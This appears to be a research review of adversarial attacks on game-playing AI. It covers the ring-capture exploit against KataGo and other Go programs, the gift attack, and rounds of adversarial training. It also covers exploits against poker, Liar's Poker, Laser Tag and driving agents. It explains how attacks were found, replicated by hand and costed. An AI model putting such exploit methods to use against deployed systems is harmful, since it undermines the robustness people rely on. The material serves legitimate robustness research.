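An attacker who could only play against a program over the internet would have a much harder time, because the cyclic adversary trained on about a million games and a service could limit how many games each customer plays. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might manage without the victim's network by training another network to predict the victim's moves. They note that this has worked in other settings with tens of millions of time steps of training, but expect Go to require even more.

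The cyclic attack took skill as well as money and access. The researchers found it only after they had noticed the passing fault, written a patch for it and started again. The GPU-days in the table cover only the runs that produced the two strongest adversaries, so the research as a whole used more computing than the table shows.

### Finding the exploit

The resources needed to find the cyclic attack were very different from those needed to carry it out.

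Wang and colleagues also tested whether an opponent needed any training to beat KataGo. They wrote four simple opponents by hand, using ideas from their trained adversary's play. One played random moves anywhere, another played random moves near the edge, and a third filled the board in a spiral. The last played Mirror Go, copying the opponent's moves reflected across a diagonal. The edge player had some success against the original KataGo when KataGo didn't search, mostly because of the points White receives for moving second, but none of the four did well once KataGo used four visits. None did well against the defended version even when it didn't search, and only Mirror Go occasionally won.

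So the passing fault was easy to find by chance, while exploiting the cyclic fault took more than just any strange play. But none of the scripts tried to build a ring, so a programmer who already knew about the cyclic fault might still be able to write a script that exploits it.

KataGo's human users had apparently not found the exploit either, partly because the adversary played a million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 270 years. People learn far more from each game than a neural network does, but they had little reason to try a plan that begins by giving away most of the board.

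The misjudgement may already have been partly known. Wang and colleagues list ring-shaped groups among the known failures of Go programs, along with ladders (long chases across the board) and some very complicated openings. They write that they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary, and that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. By their account, the attack mainly contributed a way to steer ordinary games into positions that hardly ever occur.

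The adversary's strategy took a long time to develop in training. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different stages and could find no clear strategy in the earliest wins. After about 220 million steps, the adversary was capturing large groups that had few liberties left, usually without a ring. This worked when KataGo didn't search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. The ring became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps, but the adversary still performed poorly against search until nearly 500 million.

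The best evidence in the Go experiments that the strength of the attack matters comes from KataGo playing with search. An attacker who could train for only 220 million steps would have had good reason to believe that search made KataGo safe. The frozen KataGo had the same flaw all along, but with search it looked secure until an attack used several times as much compute.

### Carrying it out

Once the adversary had found the exploit, a person could use it without any further computing. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games, then played on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there at the time, and he won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, but even 68% would be very surprising for a human playing normal Go against a program that strong.

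Pelrine also gave the program three, five and then nine handicap stones, which are extra stones it has on the board before play begins, and won each time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

He needed some skill, because the attacker has to get the program to form the ring, surround it without losing the surrounding stones, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a beginner could do this, but other players have since used the attack successfully, and Gleave and colleagues link to a video that teaches it.

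Pelrine learned a general plan from the adversary and applied it in new positions, which is evidence against one version of the strong-attack explanation. The noise that fools an image classifier has to be calculated too precisely for anyone to work out in their head. If the adversary had similarly needed an exact arrangement of stones tuned to KataGo's network, its wins might have shown only what optimisation can do to any complicated system. But the blind spot must be wide if a person can hit it without seeing the network's outputs, and that is a serious defect in the victim, however hard it was to discover.

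It also changes what the 14% means for security. Only the first attacker has to pay it. Everyone else can study the published games.

### Programs the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, and KataGo at 128 visits plays at around the level of the best human.

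These win rates are low, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength would have no realistic chance of winning even one game. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and they repeatedly played different moves.

Pelrine had no such trouble with Leela Zero, and others have used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. A human attacker can adjust the plan when the program replies unexpectedly. The adversary's play was closely fitted to its victim, as was the passing adversary's. As the passing adversary continued to train against KataGo's newest network, its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%.

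The fault is much more widely shared than the adversary's way of exploiting it, which suggests that the weakness lies in the victims. An attack that relied only on a quirk of one network should fail against networks that other teams trained separately. Gleave and colleagues note that Timbers and colleagues found a different exploit in a copy of AlphaZero, and call the two results strong evidence that AlphaZero's whole approach is intrinsically vulnerable.

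The evidence is less broad than the number of programs suggests, because all of them seem to have been built in much the same way. They learned through self-play and used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that as information passes through the network around a ring of stones, the network doesn't detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

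Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch through self-play, using a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 512 visits, the program lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. This was a weaker victim, since it needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. But the result makes it less likely that convolutional networks are the whole explanation, and leaves self-play as a leading possible cause.

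Attackers also need less access to a program if it shares a fault with one they can train against. FineArt and Golaxy, which have both lost to the attack, are closed-source, so outsiders can't freely query their networks. The attackers could learn the exploit from games against KataGo instead.

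## Whether the weakness can be trained away in Go

The obvious remedy for the cyclic attack is to train KataGo on many ring-shaped groups of stones. If its weakness is shallow, a modest number of examples should teach it to judge all such groups correctly. If the attack method can beat almost any player, a repaired KataGo will beat the old adversary but lose to a new one. The robot experiments gave only weak evidence about which is true, because Gleave and colleagues repaired one mediocre runner once. Go programs have since gone through many more rounds of repair, and they were far more skilled to begin with.

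### KataGo's own defence

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began a mild form of adversarial training, which trains a system on examples of attacks that beat it. KataGo still learned by playing itself, but about 0.08% of its games started from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wu chose these positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. He kept the share small so that KataGo would stay strong in normal games. He later raised it to a few tenths of a percent as people playing online found other rings that KataGo misjudged.

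The change worked well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won all 50 of its games against the last network from before the change, which used 200 visits. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo searched.

The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. By then, its training had used 13% as much computing as the victim's. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the game the researchers show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

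KataGo had apparently learned to resist one way of building rings without learning what makes a ring unsafe. But the attack now required more compute. The original adversary needed 1,206 GPU-days to win 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend that winning more than 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might require too much compute to be practical.

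### The gift attack and bigger rings

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness can be trained away, using KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. They estimate that with only 64 visits, both networks play better than the best human.

They started one adversary from an early version of the original, before it consistently used rings, so that it might find a new attack. After training against the December 2023 network, it won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Its entire training used 6% as much computing as the victim's.

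This adversary uses what the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move that the rule makes illegal. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo under other rules either.

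A human can avoid the loss by not offering the stones. Deeper search also helps, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits. The damage always comes a few moves after the gift, so KataGo doesn't have to search far ahead to find it. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo played without search, but not when it used 256 or 512 visits.

David Wu examined older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions the gift adversary creates, so the fault predates the later training. The adversary still won no games against the original 2022 KataGo, even when that program used only four visits. The adversary was probably too specialised to get other opponents into those positions.

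Attacks that used rings also still worked. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, switching to newer versions of KataGo as they came out. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In total, its training used 13% as much computing as the victim's. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers took this as a sign that adversarial training had left fewer shapes that worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack at 512 visits.

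In February 2024, David Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then further trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. In total, its training took 9% as much compute as the victim's. The adversary forms a larger, oblong ring, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. Pelrine found this attack much easier to copy, and he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

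These results make the earlier guess of 10,000 GPU-days look too high, although the researchers had also changed some training settings in the meantime.

The May 2024 network is the most recent version of KataGo in the paper, which was last revised in January 2025. KataGo's developers also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these because that would have required changes to their own software, so their results don't show whether those networks or later ones still lose to rings.

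### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few adversarial positions because they cared mainly about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more determined defence, starting with the 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim stopped improving. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

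The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In earlier trials, much larger shares of adversarial data had often weakened its ordinary play. Even at 18%, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

In each round, the victim was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It could still beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from all the previous rounds. This avoided the cycle that a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had imagined, in which a network learns to guard against rings in one corner, forgets this while learning about the next corner, and continues around the board forever. But the victim rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponent played very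 poor Go.

The nine adversaries kept finding new versions of the same attack, all using rings. One put a very large group of its own stones inside the ring, while others used a small group or added ko fights. Some claimed an area first and let the victim invade it, which completed the ring. These differences are subtle to a human, and anyone who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but the victim didn't generalize as easily from one version to another.

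The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including every earlier round, took 26% as much computing as training the victim. The victim's total includes the computing used to train the adversaries it had practised against.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly against its own victim at 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary beat the victims from all the rounds, even at 4,096 visits, so stopping after round eight could have given the false impression that the defence was finally working. The researchers think the less successful adversaries had got stuck refining the first strategy that worked at all.

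An outside attacker would not have these intermediate victims to practise against. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a fresh adversary against only the final victim, again starting from the early version of the original adversary. It used less than 5% as much computing as the victim and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled. Another adversary, which started from the finished version of the original, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096, using 9% as much computing as the victim in total.

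The fresh adversary also attacks a ring. It gets the victim to link parts of the ring with a shape that is normally very hard to cut, then threatens to cut that link. The victim's protecting move fills one of its own last liberties and lets the adversary capture everything. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

When the victim used 512 visits, the adversaries searched slightly more, with 600 visits, but that advantage doesn't explain their wins. The two new adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of their games against 512-visit victims when they played without any search.

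How strong the defence looks depends on how much the victim searches. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, reports the 81% win rate without mentioning that the victim used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo lost 97% of its games to the original adversary, while the hardened version lost only 4% or 5% to the two new adversaries. This is a large improvement, at least against attackers who can't practise on the intermediate versions.

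An adversary's failure to improve in training doesn't show that the hardened version is safe. The ninth adversary never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of its games against one using 65,536. An adversary that has stalled may also improve later, as the original one did against search. The starting point seems to matter too. An adversary that started from KataGo's own network made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps.

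### What KataGo may be counting wrongly

In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu theorised that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between immediate neighbours on the board, so information from across the board has to travel through many layers. He suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals along its stones. For example, if a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, the network adds one for the stone's own liberty and passes a count of four to its western neighbour.

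This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circle back and be counted again. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. David Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play rarely rewards the network for learning the correct method.

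His best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappears if he edits a position to break the ring, even when the stones inside remain surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that local counting and a shortage of examples were the main reason for the fault, but said he had no explicit evidence that the network counts this way.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the fault inside the network. They made pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken by changing or moving one or two stones. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. They then compared the network's activations for the two positions. Each layer they examined represents the board as 256 grids of numbers, called channels.

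In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the researchers broke the ring. No earlier layer showed a comparable change. As a check, the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels didn't react. The same channels differed between the 2022 network and a later, adversarially trained network when both processed the same ring, so the adversarial training seems to have altered the part of the network that responds to rings.

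This is some evidence for a narrow fault, because a general weakness would have no obvious reason to show up in a few channels that react to rings. But the researchers examined only a handful of positions, and the problem may begin before layer 26, since the differences between the two networks were already becoming clear around layer 21. The researchers also didn't alter these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The results can't confirm the counting theory either, since a network could react strongly to rings for other reasons.

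### A Go program without convolutions

If passing information step by step causes the fault, a network that doesn't work that way shouldn't have it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their vision transformer, in which a single layer can relate distant parts of the board. They trained it for 563 GPU-days.

They estimate that, at 65,536 visits, the program is slightly stronger than the best human. A version with that much search won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth in the KGS server's rankings. Its one loss to a professional began with a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed.

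The program still lost to ring attacks. After another 409 GPU-days of training against it, the original cyclic adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at the same search level, and found this attack the easiest of the new ring attacks to carry out.

The extra training for this attack used 73% as much computing as the victim's training, and the total is 467% if the original adversary's training is included. The result is good evidence that a network without convolutions can have the same fault, but it is only weak evidence of how much computing an attacker would need to find the fault from scratch.

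For comparison, the researchers also trained a small convolutional program in the same way. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so that adversary wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers. As both programs trained, they became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. If they were losing because of low general skill, we would expect them to become less vulnerable as they improved. The transformer became vulnerable at a somewhat higher level of play, so it may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of the same strength.

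The attack also works on smaller boards of 13 by 13, which is evidence against the explanation that the transformer's 16 layers are too few to process a large ring. The researchers also built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black is winning, but the transformer gives White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

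Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They mention another team's program, which combines convolutions with a transformer. It is more robust than a similar convolutional program but still misjudges some rings.

So convolutions may make rings harder to learn, but they can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, but don't rule out a problem with deep learning more generally. The transformer was also trained through self-play, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

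### How much the defences achieved

In the table, "extra training" is the computing used to train an adversary further from an earlier one. The last column also includes the earlier adversary's training and uses the higher of the two estimates of KataGo's computing.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate (victim's visits) | Extra training, GPU-days | Total cost as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
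| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% (4,096) | 2,223, from scratch | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | about 1,700 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 26% |
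| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | about 1,240 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

The defences did increase the computing needed to beat KataGo. The adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network had used about three times as much computing as the original needed to win 94% against the undefended program. But KataGo had also trained for much longer by then, so the attack still used only about a tenth as much computing as KataGo's training. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo.

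The KataGo networks fit the strong-attack view fairly well if we measure an attack's compute relative to the compute used to train the victim. The nine-round victim fits it less well, because neither of the adversaries trained only against its final version could beat it at 4,096 visits. Stephen Casper, who led the football experiments described earlier, told Scientific American that the work was "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended.

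The adversaries' lack of variety suggests that the fault lies with the victims. Nearly all the attacks that worked against deep search used rings, although some started from an adversary that already used them. If the method could cause failures in any part of any player's game, we might expect it to find many unrelated faults. The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, although it had never trained against that version. That KataGo had gone through a different defence, so the two victims evidently shared a fault that neither defence had removed.

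KataGo once misplayed the same difficult opening as the transformer, and its developers corrected this by adding positions from that opening to the training. An opening is a fairly specific sequence of moves, so examples can cover most of what matters. Rings are harder to cover because they vary in size and shape, so a program needs a general idea of when one is in danger. Amateurs grasp this easily, but the networks seem to learn it one kind of ring at a time.

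These experiments are a weaker test of whether more varied practice would solve the problem. The nine-round victim trained mostly against itself and a series of adversaries that each developed from the one before and all used rings. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

The defender has to find those attacks first, which takes far more compute than learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 needed to train the victim. The researchers therefore suggest looking for faster ways to train varied adversaries, and for training methods that might find such strategies on their own.

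They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. That could help a company that runs its program only on its own servers and can watch how people play against it. It would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a network and practise against a frozen copy in private.

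## Whether the Go result holds for other games, training methods and general-purpose AI

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable to adversarial policies. The programs that lost to the cyclic attack all learned the same game in much the same way, and rings of stones have no obvious counterpart outside Go. A good test of whether the result extends further needs a victim from another game, an independent measure of how well it plays, and an adversary trained against that victim, but few experiments have all three.

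### Two versions of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero was also in Go, so it broadens the evidence only a little. But they compared two versions of the program, which bears on whether stronger players are safer from attack. In the standard version, the network was trained to predict the winner using the final result of each game as the target. In the other, the target was the network's own prediction 25 steps later. The second version was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 Elo points.

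The stronger version was also easier to exploit. With both versions using 800 visits, an adversary won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger one and roughly 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a developer who chose between them by head-to-head play would have picked the one with worse worst-case performance. Two versions are too few to establish a trend, and both win rates are only lower bounds on how often an adversary could win. But if general weakness explained the losses, the weaker version should have lost more often.

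These adversaries had faced opponents using 800 visits from the start of training. The researchers then started training at one visit and raised the number in stages to 800, which they report improved the results to around 90%. Wang and colleagues give only 65% for the same attack at 800 visits, so the higher figure may not apply to the full search. Either way, an adversary that had looked fairly harmless became dangerous once it had easier opponents to learn from. Each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games, so few attackers could have afforded it at the time.

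### Testing the attack where the answer is known

When an attack fails, we learn something about the victim only if the attack usually finds faults when they exist. Timbers and colleagues checked this in games small enough for a computer to find the best response exactly.

Their adversary searches ahead and uses the victim's own policy to predict its replies, much as the KataGo adversary did. Card games add a difficulty, because the adversary can't see the victim's hand. It can infer something from the victim's bets, however, since it knows how the victim would bet with each hand h:

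Pr(h | bets) ∝ Pr(h) × Pr(bets | h)

Suppose the victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with a strong one and 30% of the time with a weak one. After a bet, the chance that the hand is strong is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The search therefore draws a strong hand 75% of the time and a weak one 25% of the time, and looks for moves that do well on average against these hands.

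In seven small games, the researchers attacked rough approximations to perfect play, each of which they had stopped calculating early so that it would still have faults. The adversaries won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the exact best response would have won, so in games this small the method exploits nearly all of the victim's weakness.

The method is less reliable in large games. In chess, the researchers tested it only on a player that moved at random, and it earned about 90% of the possible reward. A competent beginner should do better, so a failure against a strong chess program would have been weak evidence that the program had no faults like KataGo's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether strong chess programs have such faults.

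The small games also included two players that were almost equally exploitable, but one was harder to exploit. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, a player that always folds had an exploitability of 1.00. A rough approximation to perfect play had an exploitability of 1.01, but the adversary took longer to learn how to exploit this second player.

### Poker programs

Poker is a good test of whether ordinary self-play causes the vulnerability, because developers of poker programs usually aim for good worst-case performance. A player who always bets the same way with the same hand reveals that hand to opponents, so developers try to approximate a Nash equilibrium. In the standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation, the program plays through the game against itself many times and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more.

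Timbers and colleagues attacked Slumbot, a strong program built this way, in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute Slumbot's exploitability exactly. Their adversary won 1.26 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Slumbot would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand by folding every time, because players alternate between posting the big blind and a bet half that size.

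An older and simpler attack, local best response, had already done better. It looks a short way ahead and uses a crude poker rule to estimate what follows. When it could bet freely in every round, it won 0.52 or 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, depending on which bet sizes it could use. When researchers limited it to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 3.76 or 4.02, presumably because its crude estimates had been leading it to make bad early bets.

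Slumbot is therefore at least three times as exploitable as the newer attack suggests. Timbers and colleagues also mention that, against one fixed poker policy, local best response lost 0.87 big blinds per hand with one set of bet sizes and won 0.05 with another. A developer who had tried only the first set might have concluded that the policy was safe.

Slumbot shows that a program can have large exploitable weaknesses even if it doesn't use AlphaZero's training method or search. It provides weaker evidence about superhuman programs than KataGo does, because Timbers and colleagues call it strong but give no record against professionals.

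The famous poker programs do have such records. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepStack and Libratus, which succeeded in the two-player game, and Pluribus, the first program to defeat people at no-limit hold'em with more than two players. It also mentions DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego with a training method that approximates an equilibrium.

These records show that skilled people did not beat the programs in the matches they played. KataGo had a similar reputation for years before anyone trained an adversary against it. To show that a program is hard to beat, someone has to compute its exploitability or at least attack it with a method that has found weaknesses in comparable programs. Exploitability can be computed exactly for two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes and there are about 10^14 decision points. For the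 no-limit game, researchers have only lower bounds. A guarantee that the training method approaches an equilibrium doesn't show that a particular program is hard to beat either, because it applies to idealised training and the trained network may still be far from the equilibrium.

### An agent that became harder to exploit

In Liar's Poker, researchers measured both an agent's strength against people and its exploitability. Each player holds a few hidden digits. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s", until everyone else challenges a bid. The bidder may then raise once more. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

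Dewey and colleagues trained an agent called Solly on reduced versions of the game, mostly ones where each player holds three digits from 1 to 3. Solly learned through self-play with DeepNash's training method, which adds a correction to the reward to steer the agent towards an equilibrium. Unlike KataGo, it does not search. Its human opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers also trained an adversary, which they call a best response agent, to beat a frozen copy of Solly.

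| Game | Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's gain per 100 hands (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
| Two players, three digits | o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| Two players, three digits | Elite humans | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Two players, three digits | Adversary | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |
| Two players, five digits | Elite humans | 100 | 55% | 10 ± 10 |
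| Three players, three digits | Two elite humans | 100 | 54% | 17 ± 15 |

Solly plays Liar's Poker about as well as the best human players, but a hundred hands are too few to tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. The adversary beats Solly, though by much less than the cyclic adversary beat KataGo. Part of the reason is that luck decides many hands of Liar's Poker, so even a perfect exploiter must lose some. Even against GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model with no training in the game, Solly wins only 19 units per hundred hands.

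In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained new adversaries against frozen copies of Solly from different stages of its training. Each adversary faced two copies at once. The adversaries earned about 1.0 unit per round, half the maximum of 2, against copies with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against the most advanced copies.

That pattern fits the general-weakness explanation. Tseng and colleagues saw the reverse in Go, where two programs became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they improved. The kind of self-play may matter, because Solly's method aims for an equilibrium, while AlphaZero's and KataGo's aim to beat the current version of the program. Solly's game is also much smaller than Go, with about 10^17 states in the three-player version, so training can cover more of it.

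However, each adversary trained for only a million steps with a small network, while Solly trained on billions of hands. A larger network did no better, so network size probably wasn't the limit. But KataGo with search also looked safe until its adversary had trained for long enough. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 shows that Solly's easily found faults became fewer or less damaging, but not what an attacker would find with a tenth of Solly's training.

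Tests with language models are another sign that Solly can be beaten. On their own, all the models that Dewey and colleagues tested did worse than Solly. When the researchers added Solly's move probabilities to the prompt at each decision, most of the models improved and some did better than Solly. A model that simply followed those probabilities should play Solly evenly, so the ones that did better must have improved on Solly's play.

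### Training against a crowd

If self-play leaves gaps because an agent meets too few kinds of opponent, training against more opponents should close them. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this by training an agent against a population of n opponents that had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. The agent trained against the whole population while the opponents stayed fixed, then the opponents trained while the agent stayed fixed, and the two phases repeated.

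Each of the n opponents trained for as many steps as the agent, so the method takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the agent alone. The researchers then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it. They used two simple games and did not compare their agents with people, so their results are not evidence about superhuman players.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to overtake agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million. Some of these victims were robust and others weren't, although their training differed only in the random seed. Training victims against populations of 20 to 80 opponents slowed the attack. With 80, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as it did against the self-play victims.

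The adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Their average results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training had become unstable. An attacker could avoid the problem by keeping an earlier version of the adversary.

The defence looks much less impressive if we count all the training it required. Training one agent and 80 opponents for 25 million steps each takes 2,025 million steps, 81 times as many as training one agent alone. This made the attacker train for only about twice as long. Even the longest attack, at 50 million steps, used only about 2.5% as many steps as the defence, compared with less than 60% for the attack on self-play.

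Czempin and Gleave think the extra computing power needed to train against more opponents is often acceptable, because a defender may have far more of it than the likely attackers and can limit how often outsiders query the agent. They also note that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has stopped improving, so spare computing power can be used to add opponents instead.

The defence did better in the other game, Simple Push, in which two agents move around a plane that contains a target and a decoy. One agent, the defender, knows which is the target. The other, the aggressor, has to work it out by watching the defender. The aggressor gains when it is close to the target and the defender is far away.

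At first the attack failed altogether. The researchers then added a channel through which each agent could send one of 50 signals to the other at each step. The signals had no effect on movement or scoring, so a perfect player would ignore them. An adversary playing the defender then got almost twice the return of the self-play defender. The attack worked with 50 signals or more and failed with fewer than 25.

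The robot experiments didn't show whether humanoids were easier to exploit than ants because they had more inputs or because their physical task was harder. In Simple Push, the physical task stayed the same and only the number of inputs changed. The result supports the view that extra inputs themselves give an attacker more to exploit, which favours the strong-attack explanation.

But training against two opponents removed most of the vulnerability to adversarial policies. Under attack, the resulting agents did about as well as self-play agents did against ordinary opponents. An adversary had to train for at least as long as its victim to do better than those ordinary opponents. Training against more than two opponents brought no clear further benefit. Because the vulnerability was so easy to reduce, these results suggest that it came from a gap in self-play training.

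Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which may have little to do with the number of inputs. Simple Push allows only a handful, Laser Tag allows more, and Go presumably allows far more than either. Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program that resisted one kind of ring did not necessarily resist the next. A population of opponents that differ only in their starting weights might never play a ring.

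### Video games and football

Fighting games are closer to Go in the variety of play they allow. *FightLadder*, a 2024 benchmark, covers five of them, including Street Fighter II. An agent sees each frame as a colour image of 128 by 100 pixels, or 38,400 numbers, whereas the robots' adversaries could control only 24. The agent also has to learn special moves that require pressing several buttons in the right order.

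The benchmark includes two methods that use more varied opponents than plain self-play. League training, which DeepMind developed for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, uses a large group of agents with different goals, including some agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Policy-space response oracles repeatedly add a new agent trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. The chapter concludes that existing methods are still limited in two-player games with visual input and many possible strategies, at least without many human games to learn from.

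This suggests that varied opponents don't necessarily produce a robust player, but it's poor evidence about strong agents. The benchmark checks basic skill with a run of 12 computer-controlled characters of increasing difficulty, and beating them is a much lower standard than beating expert players.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* examines TiZero, then one of the best agents for a simulated football game. The paper uses a search method called MADRID to look for starting situations that TiZero handles badly. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, makes small changes to situations it has already found, and keeps those in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy. The faults it found included mistakes involving the offside rule.

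This search chooses where play begins, which an opponent can't do. The situations it finds resemble the Go position that Michael Dennis built by hand, which KataGo misplayed but would never have met in a real game. The football result therefore shows that an agent with good average results has scattered weak spots, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could reach them.

### Agents that learned without self-play

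The best way to test whether the vulnerability comes from self-play or is common to trained agents in general is to attack an agent trained without self-play. Czempin and Gleave describe such an experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, using simulated self-driving cars that had learned by imitating examples of driving. Adversarial vehicles learned to cause collisions with these cars, even when the researchers allowed only collisions that the victim could have prevented.

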